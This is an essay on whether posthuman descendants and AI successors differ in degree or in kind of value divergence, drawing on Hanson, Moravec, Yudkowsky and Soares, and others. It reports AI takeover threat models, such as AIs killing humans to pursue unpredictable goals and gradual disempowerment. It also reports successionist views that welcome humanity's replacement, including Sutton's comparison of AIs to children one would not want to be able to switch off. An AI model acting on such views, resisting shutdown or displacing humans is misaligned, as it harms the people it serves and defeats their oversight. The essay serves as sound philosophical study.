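# Do Posthuman Descendants and AI Successors Differ in Degree or in Kind of Value Divergence?

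## What is being compared, and what "degree" and "kind" mean

Posthuman descendants and AI successors might each steer the far future once people like us no longer do. Posthuman descendants are members of the human lineage whom culture, selection or technology has changed so much that they are no longer human in the present sense. AI successors are artificial minds that come to steer the future in place of humans. Futurists, economists and AI researchers have long disputed how the values of the two would compare.

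One side holds that human descendants, after enough change, would have values as foreign to ours as those of AI successors. On that view the difference is at most one of degree, and much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. The other side replies that artificial minds could develop goals that no line of evolved minds would ever reach, which would make the difference one of kind. Both sides use "degree" and "kind" loosely, and part of their disagreement depends on which successors they mean and how they measure the difference.

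### From "mind children" to successionism

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a future in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that humans already keep much of what they pass on outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, that culture can continue to evolve without human biology. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec wrote that, depending on the reader's point of view, humanity would have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something quite new. Whether these describe the same event is close to what people now dispute. Moravec expected continuity. In *Robot* (1999), he called the machines children because they would grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values".

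Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, built on this picture. In 2023 he argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that human culture changes so much, and ever faster, that our descendants would be "unaligned" (would have values other than the ones we want them to have) even if nobody built AI. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* he called future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" and credited the phrase "mind children" to Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

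His best-known opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrased the start of their case as the claim that we can know natural selection or training produced a mind and still know little about what it will want outside the conditions that produced it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

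Successionism, the view that replacement of humanity by AI successors would be acceptable or good, goes further than anything in Hanson's forecast of cultural change. Its adherents do not share one argument:

- Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" at a birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, according to a press report that Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) took up.
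- Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner for his work in AI, compared AIs to children whom a parent would not want to be able to switch off; in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* he also denied that there is anything "sacred about human DNA".
- Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, runs symposia under Moravec's old phrase. The Center for Genetics and Society carried his definition of a worthy successor: an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly have it, and not humanity, determine the future of life.

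Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, said that these people are few but have great influence. They also meet resistance at their own gatherings. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, telling one such symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

Resignation to replacement by AI is easy to confuse with successionism. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* counts ideologies as successionist if they present replacement as inevitable or desirable, but a person can expect an outcome without welcoming it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reported a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence but said it was not the outcome he preferred.

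The other is the wish to become posthuman oneself. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguished people who want posthumans to be transformed versions of us from people who would build autonomous AIs from scratch and let them displace us. Torres, who opposes both, put Sam Altman of OpenAI in the former group. In a 2017 blog post, cited in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote that humanity could either serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out a successful merger with the machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) In October 2026, Musk used the same image more cheerfully on X, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars is a "great success condition" for such a bootloader (quoted in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity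 Foment War?*).

Many people who fear AI successors would welcome posthuman descendants, and they need some reason to treat the two differently. So the dispute over degree and kind is not between supporters of present-day humanity and supporters of machines.

### Values, drift and lineages

In this dispute, a value is a state of the world or a way of acting that an agent favours and would promote if it had the power. An agent holds a final value for its own sake and an instrumental value for what it leads to. Most people value money instrumentally and their children's happiness for its own sake. The distinction matters for interpreting history, because parents who have smaller families once fewer infants die have changed their instrumental values but perhaps not their final ones. It also matters for forecasting, because minds with quite different final values may all want energy, security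 and influence as means.

Value drift is change over time in what a population or lineage cares about, whether or not earlier members would approve of it. Value divergence is how far a successor's values are from ours at a given time. Drift can be large while divergence stays small if values shift back and forth. Drift also includes change for the better. A slaveholder of 1750 might have hated the moral views of his great-grandchildren, yet accepted them after learning the facts and thinking the matter through. Philosophers call this kind of acceptance endorsement on reflection, and it often differs from what people approve of at the time.

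A lineage is a chain of minds in which each generation is produced and shaped by the one before. This definition doesn't require shared DNA, a point Hanson stresses. His Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* takes the term from the general theory of Darwinian selection, which favours things that tend to cause similar future things with a similar tendency. Those future things are the descendants. Someone who learns a habit from you is then your descendant with respect to that habit, and so is an AI that learns it. Torres, by contrast, describes such AIs as beings we create that have no evolutionary relation to us. To leave open whether AIs are descendants, this report uses "posthuman descendants" only for lineages that run through people, including people whom technology has altered beyond recognition, and "AI successors" for minds that began as artefacts.

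### Four measures of difference

Distance is how far a successor's values end up from ours. It has no agreed unit, but we can construct a rough one. Let V(f) be the worth of a future f by our present values, on a scale where an empty universe scores 0 and the best attainable future scores 1. Let f_S be the future that a successor S would bring about if nothing stood in its way. The distance of S is 1 − V(f_S). A successor with exactly our values has a distance of 0. A paperclipper, the usual shorthand for an agent whose preferred future would be worthless by our values, has a distance of 1, and a successor that filled the world with suffering would have a distance above 1. On this measure, posthuman descendants and AI successors differ in degree if both keep something we care about, with distances of, say, 0.4 and 0.7, and in kind if descendants always keep something and AI successors keep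 nothing.

The scale's weak point is the word "our", because people alive today disagree with one another, and people of the past disagreed with us more. In *AI Vs. Human Value Drift*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked readers to consider how alien Aztec values were. V is therefore better read as a family of functions, one for each present outlook, and a claim about distance is firm only if it holds for most of them.

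Goal space is the set of all goals that some possible mind could have. The reach of a process P, written R(P, t), is the part of goal space that P could arrive at in time t. If a human lineage could eventually reach every goal that AI development can, and AI development only gets there sooner, the difference is one of degree. A difference in kind requires some goals that AI development can reach and no human lineage can reach for any t. Hanson's critics suspect that such goals make up most of goal space. Hanson grants that humans are one kind of mind in a "vast space of possible minds", so both sides agree that the space is large but disagree about which parts of it each process can reach.

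Reach covers only what a process could produce. How likely each outcome is depends on a probability distribution over R(P, t), and processes with the same reach can have very different distributions. Shuffling and sorting can both leave a deck of cards in perfect order, but sorting is far more likely to. Many arguments about AI treat a wide reach as if it implied a large expected distance, while many replies treat mild behaviour so far as if it implied a narrow reach.

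Path is how values change over time, specifically whether the steps are small and whether those who live through them approve. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts our own evolution from chimps with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, the llamas become very clever and morally good, and they peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The post calls the second a different kind of process, even though it stipulates that the llamas are good. On the path measure, then, two successors could hold identical values and still differ in kind, because one came from a chain in which each generation raised the next and the other came from outside that chain.

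Neither test, small steps or approval, cleanly separates human change from AI change. Human change often fails the approval test. In *AI is Acceleration*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observed that descendants have consistently changed their priorities, norms and values "even when ancestors disapproved". Change brought by AI might pass the small-steps test. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without a coup, as machines outcompete them in one function after another. They still called the result an existential catastrophe, so gradual change alone is evidently not reassuring. AI change can also win human approval. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argued for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift through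 reflection, once people have aligned and tested them.

Approval at each step does not guarantee approval of the whole change. Even if each of fifty generations endorses its children's values, the first may still find the last monstrous. Anyone who uses the path of change to justify a distant outcome has to say whose endorsement counts, and whether it must cover the whole change or only the next step.

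Treatment of predecessors means what happens to the people already there when the successors take over. Hanson allowed in his 2023 post that a single AI that suddenly improved itself and conquered everything would be less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans. In the slower case, older minds might be "allowed to retire peacefully" and live off their investments, though he added that this is far from assured. Moravec forecast in 1993 a "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race", with taxes on robot industries paying for the pensions. Two successors would differ in kind if predecessors lost rank and wealth under one but lost their lives under the other. That difference need not separate descendants from AIs. Torres thinks it wholly implausible that ruling posthumans would keep an obsolete species around to use up resources.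 Treatment is also partly independent of how far the successors' values are from ours, since a successor with alien values might keep a bargain that protects us, and close relatives have often slaughtered one another.

*OK If Kids Grow Up Fast?*, on Overcoming Bias, lists the three main reasons Hanson heard when he asked people worried about AI why they would treat AI descendants differently from biological ones. One is that AI values would eventually change much more than human ones, which is a claim about distance and reach. Another is that AI would make social change too fast, which is a claim about path. The third is doubt that machines made of other materials would be conscious, which concerns whether successors matter and fits none of the four measures. A successor could share all our values, act on them faithfully and have no experiences, and many people would consider that future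 empty. We could settle whether successors are conscious without learning anything about value divergence.

### Why a difference of degree can matter as much

How much a difference matters depends on its size and probability, even though a difference in kind sounds weightier than one of degree. Suppose that posthuman descendants would keep 60 per cent of the value of the best possible future, and AI successors 1 per cent. (These figures, and those that follow, are invented for illustration.) Both keep some value, so the difference in distance is one of degree, but by our values the posthuman future is worth sixty times as much.

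Now suppose that descendants are certain to keep 40 per cent, while AI successors have a one in ten chance of producing a worthless future and otherwise keep 60 per cent. Only the AI process can produce a worthless future, so the two differ in kind on the measure of reach. Yet the expected worth of the AI future is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, against 0.40 for the human one. Someone maximising expected worth would choose the AI future, while someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose the descendants.

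Hanson could be right that the difference is only one of degree, and his critics could still be right to fear AI far more than they fear their great-grandchildren. Even if the critics proved that AI development can lead to values no human lineage could reach, that would not show how often it leads to bad ones.

### Four test cases

Since "human descendants" and "AI" each cover a wide range, much depends on which members of the range one sets side by side. Four cases mark it out:

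- (a) unmodified humans in 300 years;
- (b) a human lineage edited and selected for 100,000 years;
- (c) an AI trained on human text that goes on to train its own successors;
- (d) an AI optimised from scratch for one narrow goal.

| Case | Distance | Reach | Path | Treatment of predecessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Modest at past rates of change, larger if change speeds up | What human brains can learn to want | Parents raise children, with or without approval | No one alive today is left to mistreat, barring much longer lives |
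| (b) | Unknown | Wider than (a), since genes no longer hold still | Long and perhaps gradual; approval uncertain | Depends on how unmodified humans fare beside the modified |
| (c) | Unknown; the starting point is close to human | Disputed | Possibly very fast; people may or may not oversee it | Falls on people now alive if it comes soon |
| (d) | Close to 1 | Any goal that an optimiser can aim at | A break | Humans survive only if the goal needs them |

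Hanson's tests help show why (a) and (d) are easy to compare. He wrote that the descendants most worth indulging include those who inherit more features from us and who least hurt other descendants. The AI in case (d), built to maximise one quantity, inherits almost nothing from us and has no reason to spare anyone in its way. Hanson put pebbles that somebody kicks into other pebbles at the bottom of his scale, because they are technically descendants but share very few features with the kicker. The AI resembles the pebbles in its values, but it would keep acting for much longer.

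Hanson raised the possibility of a world that goes through as much cultural change in a decade as we would in a thousand years at current rates. Three centuries at that pace would equal 30,000 years of change at ours, which would bring (a) much of the way to (b). But the people of (a) would still have human bodies, infancies and brains, which (d) lacks.

The debate is heated partly because each side has a different case in mind. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* describes Hanson's AIs as starting out somewhat human-like and keeping many aspects of us even in the distant future, whereas the post's author fears "SquiggleBots", another name for paperclippers. Hanson is defending (c), while his critic is attacking (d). People who find human descendants reassuring tend to picture (a), while Hanson has something nearer to (b) in mind.

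Simple arguments for either side fail when (b) is compared with (c). According to Hanson, many critics trust that niceness is rooted in human DNA, which changes so slowly that it will act as a "values lockbox" for at least the next few centuries. That may be enough for (a), but in (b) people rewrite the DNA itself, and 100,000 years is far longer than a few centuries. On the other side, the idea of an AI with a goal unrelated to anything human does not fit (c) at the start, because its makers trained it on human writing. Hanson thinks that today's language models are more law-abiding and pro-social than most humans. It is unclear how much of this behavior reflects values rather than skill at producing what people like to read, and how much of it would survive as the AI trains a successor and that successor trains another.

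Moravec's 1993 essay describes how the two cases could converge. Its "Exes" are either humans who gave up their legal standing to rebuild themselves in space or automated companies whose parent firms had failed. The ex-companies begin with laws that humans built into them, but those laws lose significance as the companies alter themselves without direction from human voters. The ex-humans begin with human decency and mostly keep it, Moravec thought, since few would choose to become psychopaths. Both groups redesign themselves at will and trade design tips, and the differences due to their origins fade. This is an early form of the view that the two differ only in degree, and it assumes that both groups start out decent enough for trade and reputation to keep them so.

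A fair comparison of (b) with (c) also has to specify whether time is measured in years or in generations. At 25 years to a generation, 100,000 years of human descent is about 4,000 generations. An AI lineage that trained a new generation every month would pass that number in about 333 years. Comparing the two over equal calendar time therefore favours the humans, who will have had fewer chances to drift. Using an equal number of generations removes that advantage, but one generation of AI training may still change values by a different amount than one human upbringing does.

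## The argument from cultural change: human descendants would diverge too

Robin Hanson's case that our own descendants would become strangers to us does not depend on machines. In his 2023 blog post he set AI aside and made three assumptions:

- Humans are very plastic culturally, as anthropologists have documented at length.
- Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
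- Past trends and the best available theories suggest that worldwide rates of technological and economic change will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

For short, these are plasticity, tracking and acceleration. Hanson concluded that our descendants will probably soon have very different cultures, including different values, and so will be unaligned with us. If this happens soon enough, some of us will still be alive and in conflict with people more powerful than we are. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years at today's pace. That is more change than has occurred since the eleventh century, because change was slower for most of that time.

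The argument has two gaps. Tracking is about culture in general, but the conclusion is about values, and a people can change its tools, diet and language without changing what it values for its own sake. The conclusion also says only that descendants will be very different from us, which leaves open whether they will be as different as AI successors. Hanson addressed this comparison by posing a challenge to his readers. Most who replied worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, because they presumed that humans must share more of our values, but he reported that they could hardly explain why. Their difficulty in explaining this is only weak evidence that no explanation exists.

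### How Hanson arrived at it

The argument predates the current debate about language models. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their late-2008 blog posts debating whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. In a post from that December, Hanson describes what the future inherits from the past as a stock of innovations. Some are held in cells and bodies, some in human minds, and the rest in the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition produced these innovations, which carry values as well as beliefs, mostly implicitly. Newer layers of the stock grow faster than older ones, so people switch to them when they can, as farmers did when they gave up hunting. Hanson thought that within a century people might also give up biological brains and become "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains.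 He wrote that beliefs and values should keep changing as the stock grows.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson for an example, and whether any change of values would strike him as a disaster. He argued that if very few future agents share your values, you should expect the future to contain little that you value, unless you can name some good that almost any agents would bring about. If you can't, you should be willing to take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. His example was a society of ems who are only mildly upset by death when other recent copies of them live on. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him.

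The example does little to support his case. An em who is untroubled by losing one copy may care about survival as much as we do, but believe that it survives in the remaining copy. Its final values may be the same as ours even though its circumstances differ. Yudkowsky had asked about agents who want different things for their own sake, and an example of those would have been harder to accept calmly.

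Hanson returned to value drift in a later post, which Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, quoted in an online thread under the name bgarfinkel. Hanson saw no obvious limit to the values that human culture can express. He thought genetic engineering would widen the range, and that ems would inherit human plasticity and might add to it by editing their own brains. He granted that AI could in principle have any values at all, but he thought such wide divergence less likely in the shorter run because he expected AIs to fill social roles close to those of humans, or roles that humans used to fill.

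Hanson also allowed that AI might speed up change, which matters to people with "intermediate discount rates". A discount rate measures how much less someone cares about an event the further off it is. Someone who cares nothing for the distant future will ignore slow drift, and someone who cares about all times equally will mind it just as much whenever it comes, so only people between these extremes have a reason to mind that it comes sooner. Hanson doubted even this reason, because he thought altruistic discounting should follow the pace of change instead of the calendar. Garfinkel, who was not persuaded by the post, replied that human biology creates very strong biases toward certain values, even if it sets no hard limits, and that AI systems need not have the same biases.

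By April 2023, Hanson had also offered an explanation of why people fear AI more than human descendants. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) compares that fear to "othering", the habit of treating a group as dangerously different in order to exclude or dominate it. The comparison may explain some of the fear, but it cannot show that the difference is small, since people have also feared groups that did mean them harm.

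### Whether the case against AI condemns every descendant

Hanson had earlier argued that human descendants will change a great deal. In September 2025 he criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that its reasoning against AI would also condemn any descendants who change. He reconstructed the book's case in two strands.

One strand of the argument concludes that AI will kill us. It starts from the previous section's premise that a mind's origin reveals little about what it will later want. It would have been hard to foresee that evolution would produce peacocks with giant tails, or creatures who like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception. Similarly, we can't predict from an AI's training what it will want long afterwards, when it is powerful enough to kill us. Most of the things it could want are easier to get if it does kill us, so it will. The other strand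 concludes that a future full of AIs will contain little value. Joyful minds, or minds that embody value in any way, are rare among possible minds, so any given process of selection or training is unlikely to produce them.

Hanson objected that these arguments "prove way too much" because their structure is not specific to AI. Selection and training, broadly understood to include upbringing and culture, will shape human descendants too. He invited readers to divide all future creatures, in any way they liked, into a small "us" and a big "them". The same reasoning implies that the big group will kill the small one, because it will be stronger and we cannot predict what it will want, and that we ought to prevent any large and changed population from ever existing. Since the second strand implies that joy is unlikely on both sides, it is also unclear who would be worse off.

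This is a reductio: if an argument also proves something absurd, one of its steps must be wrong. Hanson named three claims that he thought we could reasonably doubt:

- that subjective joy and happiness are very rare, when they seemed to him likely to be common;
- that a mind's earlier selection or training allows no predictions at all about it;
- that all influence over a successor must come early, when there might instead be a long period of reacting to its behaviour and rewarding some of it.

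The 2023 and 2025 arguments are compatible, though they can look opposed. In terms of the four measures, Hanson expects the distance of human descendants to be well above 0, and he denies that anyone has shown that the distance of changed minds in general is close to 1.

Critics can escape the reductio if they find a step that holds for AI but fails for human descendants. Hanson considered two that people had suggested to him. The first was that AI might change faster. He replied that cultural change should also be quite fast, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time independently of the rate of events the creatures themselves experience. The second was that human desires are much less pliable than those of AIs. He thought this difference was much smaller than claimed, because culture already makes people pliable, and he suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares regard culture as minor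 next to DNA.

A third candidate comes from Hanson's own premise of plasticity. How much we can infer about a mind's later wants from its origin is a matter of degree. Human cultures have raised people with roughly the same brain in thousands of different settings, and we can look up what those people went on to want. We have no comparable record for superhuman AIs. The premise that we can infer little from origins is therefore weaker for human descendants than for AIs, and the argument built on it can be worrying for AIs but feeble for human descendants. This defence does not extend to a lineage that has spent 100,000 years rewriting its genes, since our record covers only people with roughly our genes. It is also not the main ground that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. In passages that Hanson quotes, they predict a psychology almost wholly unlike anything that human evolution and culture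 have produced.

Commentators also dispute how unpredictable evolved wants were. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's essay, thought that the taste for ice cream and sucralose was foreseeable. He argued that any mind with limited resources needs detectors for useful subgoals, such as finding sugar, and that these detectors will check only a few features, so anything new that shares those features will set them off. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, answered that this account fails for peacocks' tails and for much of human life, including poetry, chess, comedy and monasticism, which nobody could have derived from natural selection. Grunewald offered these examples as support for the view that a mind's wants are unpredictable, in possibly dangerous ways. But few of us wish that our ancestors had prevented poetry, so the future may keep its worth even if a successor acquires wants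 that nobody foresaw.

### Whether people's deepest values have changed

The best available test of plasticity is a set of conversations Hanson held with AI researchers and commentators. Frank Lantz, a game designer, wrote up three of them in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. He edited, compressed and paraphrased what he heard and asked readers not to treat the lines as direct quotations, so what follows is the gist of the positions as he understood them.

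Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubted that human values have changed as much as Hanson thinks. Gender roles, religion and work have changed, but she suspected that these reflect instrumental values, and that core values, such as the enjoyment of happiness, have stayed much the same. Hanson replied first that ancient people cared little for happiness compared with us, and second that people know what they do but have only a poor idea why. They cannot say whether they want money so that others will like them or want others to like them so that they can make money, and the same goes for sex, children and friendship. Grace agreed. *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Foresight Institute's summary of a session Hanson gave on the subject, also describes values as diverse even within one person and often hard to determine.

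This reply weakens Grace's claim that the core is stable, but it weakens Hanson's claim just as much. If we can't tell which values are final, we can't learn from history that final values have changed. Suppose a society's visible norms depend on both what its members finally want and the circumstances in which they pursue it. Circumstances differ enormously between a Bronze Age village and a modern city, so we should expect different norms whether or not the final wants have changed. To show that they have changed, one would need to find societies in similar circumstances with lasting differences in norms.

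A participant in the bgarfinkel thread made a similar argument. Over centuries, vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops resemble India's. Garfinkel accepted that such variation matters and can last, and added that Europe has been mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for over a thousand years. These cases show that cultural differences in norms can persist even in fairly similar surroundings. They are still compatible with Grace's view, because a vegetarian who believes that animals have souls like ours and a meat-eater who does not may disagree about the facts while caring equally about the suffering of creatures with souls.

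Grace had a further argument that Hanson's reply does not address. She was confident that she would not like a world in which nothing happened except that a number in a ledger kept growing, even though she could not say exactly what she did care about. Someone can be unsure what their final values are and still be sure that certain worlds contain nothing they value. That is enough to rank some futures, and the fear of AI is largely a fear of such worlds. Hanson asked in return whether she would be horrified to learn that a wish for status explained most of her own behaviour. She answered that someone who has and enjoys experiences differs from a process that merely drives a number up, however alike the two look from outside.

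How much values have changed also depends on how abstractly one describes them. Hanson gave the example of a person who would not mind losing a particular song so long as hip hop survived, or losing hip hop so long as music did, or even losing music if people enjoyed something else complex and skilful in its place. He found no principle for deciding where to stop. Human values change every few years if we describe them as attachments to particular songs, but they may never have changed if we describe them as the enjoyment of skill and expression. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* used the more abstract kind of description when he listed a child's laughter, dance, spring sunshine and a good meal as a "core to the Human Experience" that histories of cultural difference overlook. Grace's own answer was that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value, at whichever level.

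Hanson was not sure that an answer always exists. Economists infer what people value from their choices, and this method gives precise results only for options close to those people have faced. Hanson found that he had no strong intuitions about remote options. If he is right, the previous section's measure of distance is precise for nearby futures and vague for exotic ones, and some claims that posthuman descendants would keep or lose what we care about are neither definitely true nor definitely false. But the ledger world is remote and still easy to judge, so the measure is not vague for every remote future.

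### Whether ancient people would approve of us

Ancient people are to us roughly what we are to our descendants, so how they would judge our world is evidence of how we might judge the future. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, expected the ancients to be fairly generous. In Lantz's paraphrase, he thought some of them, especially the devout, would consider our world very bad, but an average Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and find much to like.

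Hanson asked Mowshowitz to separate gains in power from changes in attitude. This is a fair request, because the ancients could approve of our longer lives and sounder houses without sharing our values. Mowshowitz expected them to have mixed reactions to our attitudes at first but to endorse most modern views after reflection, and he gave the rejection of slavery as an example. Hanson replied with a list of things the ancients would deplore. We have stopped worshipping their gods, we neglect our family lines and elders, and we talk back to authority. We indulge ourselves, put romance before duty to family, and are more promiscuous. We also command and destroy nature on a scale that would trouble many of them.

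Mowshowitz replied that most of the old customs had served prosperity and social order. He said that much ancient worship was a kind of trade, and that a man who had honoured Apollo for practical reasons would stop once he learned that those reasons no longer held. Hanson countered that people do not hold their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death as means to an end, whatever function those attitudes may serve. This is Hanson's strongest point. A father who wants his grandsons to tend the family shrine does not want it because shrines keep villages orderly, and learning that the police now keep order would not console him.

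Approval after long exposure is hard to interpret because people's values are plastic. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and the third of Hanson's partners in Lantz's account, guessed that Plato would find our world ordinary if he spent a decade in it. A decade might give Plato the facts and time to think, in which case his approval would be endorsement on reflection. It might also turn him into a modern man, as a decade in Persia would have turned him into a Persian. One test would be to send modern people to ancient Athens for ten years. If they came to approve of slavery as readily as Plato came to reject it, then his conversion was assimilation and would not be evidence of shared values. Nobody can run this test, and intuitions about its result probably account for much of the disagreement.

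Mowshowitz also said that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. That is a modern judgement of ancient values, but the forecast about descendants requires an ancient judgement of modern values. The two judgements can differ, since people in a tolerant age may accept the values of a strict age whose people would never have accepted theirs. The verdict would also depend on who was judging, since an Athenian slave would need less reflection than his owner to welcome abolition.

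Hanson and Mowshowitz were closer on what people would say in advance. In 2023 Hanson wrote that most people would have voted against most of the changes in history if they had understood what was coming. He pointed to nuclear energy, which the public thought it could picture vividly fifty years ago and in effect rejected. Mowshowitz thought that people shown a world with abundant nuclear power would recognise the rejection as a mistake. An advance vote therefore reflects fear of the unfamiliar at least as much as a difference in values. But Hanson also held that argument seldom changes values and that people mostly go along with the world around them. If he is right, nothing in the process of cultural change steers values toward what earlier people would endorse on reflection, and any match needs another explanation, such as a shared human nature.

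### From foragers to farmers to industry

The argument uses past cultural change to forecast future change by assuming that cultural change tracks economic growth. According to Lantz, Hanson estimated that the economy doubles roughly every 15 years today, whereas a few centuries ago it took about 1,000 years to double, and 20,000 years ago it took about a quarter of a million years. If cultural change kept strict pace with growth, the amount of change in any period would be proportional to the number of doublings in it. The table applies Hanson's doubling times to periods of round length.

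| Period | Doubling time | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, from 100,000 years ago | 250,000 years | 90,000 years | 0.4 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 10 |
| Industry | 15 years | 250 years | 17 at most |
| A decade at fifty times today's rate | 0.3 years | 10 years | 33 |

On this strict reading, the industrial centuries may have changed culture more than millennia of farming did, and a single decade after the acceleration would bring about twice as much change as the industrial age. It also implies that foragers hardly changed in 90,000 years. This fits poorly with plasticity, because much of the variety that anthropologists describe comes from small societies whose economies barely grew. If values could vary so widely among them, growth is not the only thing that changes values, and perhaps not the main one.

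Garfinkel's account of the same history supports a looser link between growth and value change. Nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that hierarchies and gender divisions would harden. Values changed with the shift to farming, but he thought that technology and economics caused this to a significant degree, rather than the reverse. He guessed that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. On this view, the available technology favours some kinds of society, which then spread and last. Growth changes values when it changes which ways of life succeed, so ten doublings that leave the way of life intact might change them very little.

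Hanson's favourite example fits the looser link better than the strict one. Lantz reports that Hanson described foragers and farmers as having different values. Cultures that persist, grow and attract imitators spread their practices, and under farming these included hierarchy and obedience to authority. Over the past few centuries, wealth has eased the pressures that favoured those practices, and people have partly returned to forager values. They are more obedient at work than farmers were, but at home they favour democracy, travel, art and looser sexual rules, much as foragers did.

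Suppose we score deference to authority from 0 to 10, and give foragers 2, farmers 9 and modern people at home 4. (The scores are invented.) The total drift is 12 points, 7 up and then 5 down, but modern people end up only 2 points from foragers. On this trait, the largest burst of economic growth in history has brought people closer to their remote ancestors. The inference from values tracking economic conditions to unaligned descendants requires growing divergence, which rapid drift does not guarantee.

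The same history changes how we should read the list that Hanson gave Mowshowitz. Almost everything on it (lineage, elders, obedience, self-restraint, family duty) is a farmer value that modern people have relaxed. A forager might object to few of those changes, and would probably mind our treatment of nature most. So the list shows that our values are far from those of the farmers of antiquity, but not that each new age moves further from all earlier ones.

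Two explanations of the return to forager ways imply different futures. Grace could say that people never lost their forager tastes, and that farming societies suppressed them until wealth made suppression unnecessary. In that case, values can change under pressure but return when it lifts. Hanson could answer that the looser ways returned because they suit rich societies, not because people had kept a taste for them, and that a new environment would favour something no human has yet wanted. History fits both explanations, since people in every past society had much the same genes.

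According to Lantz, Hanson told Aaronson that laughter, love, anger, law, markets and language exist for functional reasons, so some version of each should last, although future love and laughter may differ from ours. Hanson thinks the values most likely to be lost are those that arose as by-products and serve no function. His most confident prediction was that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. He therefore expects considerable divergence, but within limits. Garfinkel, asked whether values would drift arbitrarily far without further technology, said they certainly would not. The person who asked him thought that even the people of 150,000 years ago were not very different from us on an absolute scale.

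### What would drive the acceleration

The fiftyfold speed-up is an extrapolation from very few events. Hanson and Yudkowsky record that in 2008 Hanson counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement among tools in all of human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate. The doubling time fell from 250,000 years to 1,000, a factor of 250, and then from 1,000 years to 15, a factor of about 67, so another jump of the same kind would exceed fifty. But two ratios cannot establish that a third jump is due within a century.

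It is also unclear that the jump would come without machine minds. A fiftyfold rise would make the economy double in under four months, and people who take two decades to grow up could hardly supply the labour or the ideas for that. In the 2008 debate, which was about machine minds, Hanson guessed at a doubling time of between a week and a month. Aaronson, in Lantz's account, found it hard to imagine technology advancing without moving toward AI. If machine minds are what makes the acceleration likely, then culture would change much more slowly in a future without AI, and the argument would no longer show that our descendants will soon be unaligned anyway.

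Ems are machine minds that begin as copies of particular people, so they count as posthuman descendants. Hanson told Aaronson that a world populated only by ems would still grow strange, with no obvious limit. But this forecast is about minds that can copy and edit themselves, and most people who trust their great-grandchildren more than AI are not thinking of such minds.

Hanson also thought that people would adapt as fast as the world changed, even if the economy doubled every year. When Mowshowitz asked who "people" were, Hanson said he meant whoever dominates the economy. Mowshowitz believed that humans are already near the limit of what they can adjust to. If ordinary humans dominate the economy, their capacity to adapt keeps the speed of change well below fiftyfold. Change can exceed that limit only once someone else dominates the economy, and by then it is no longer purely cultural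 change among people like us.

Hanson's more recent work describes a way that values could diverge without acceleration. His university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, says he has been focusing on the worldwide fall in fertility and on "cultural drift" as its underlying cause. He means cultural change that adaptive pressures no longer guide, which is narrower than value drift as defined here. The motto of an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, is that cultural evolution is humanity's superpower "and we broke it". Garfinkel had already conjectured in a footnote that if selection pressures became much weaker, random drift might become relatively more important than it has been.

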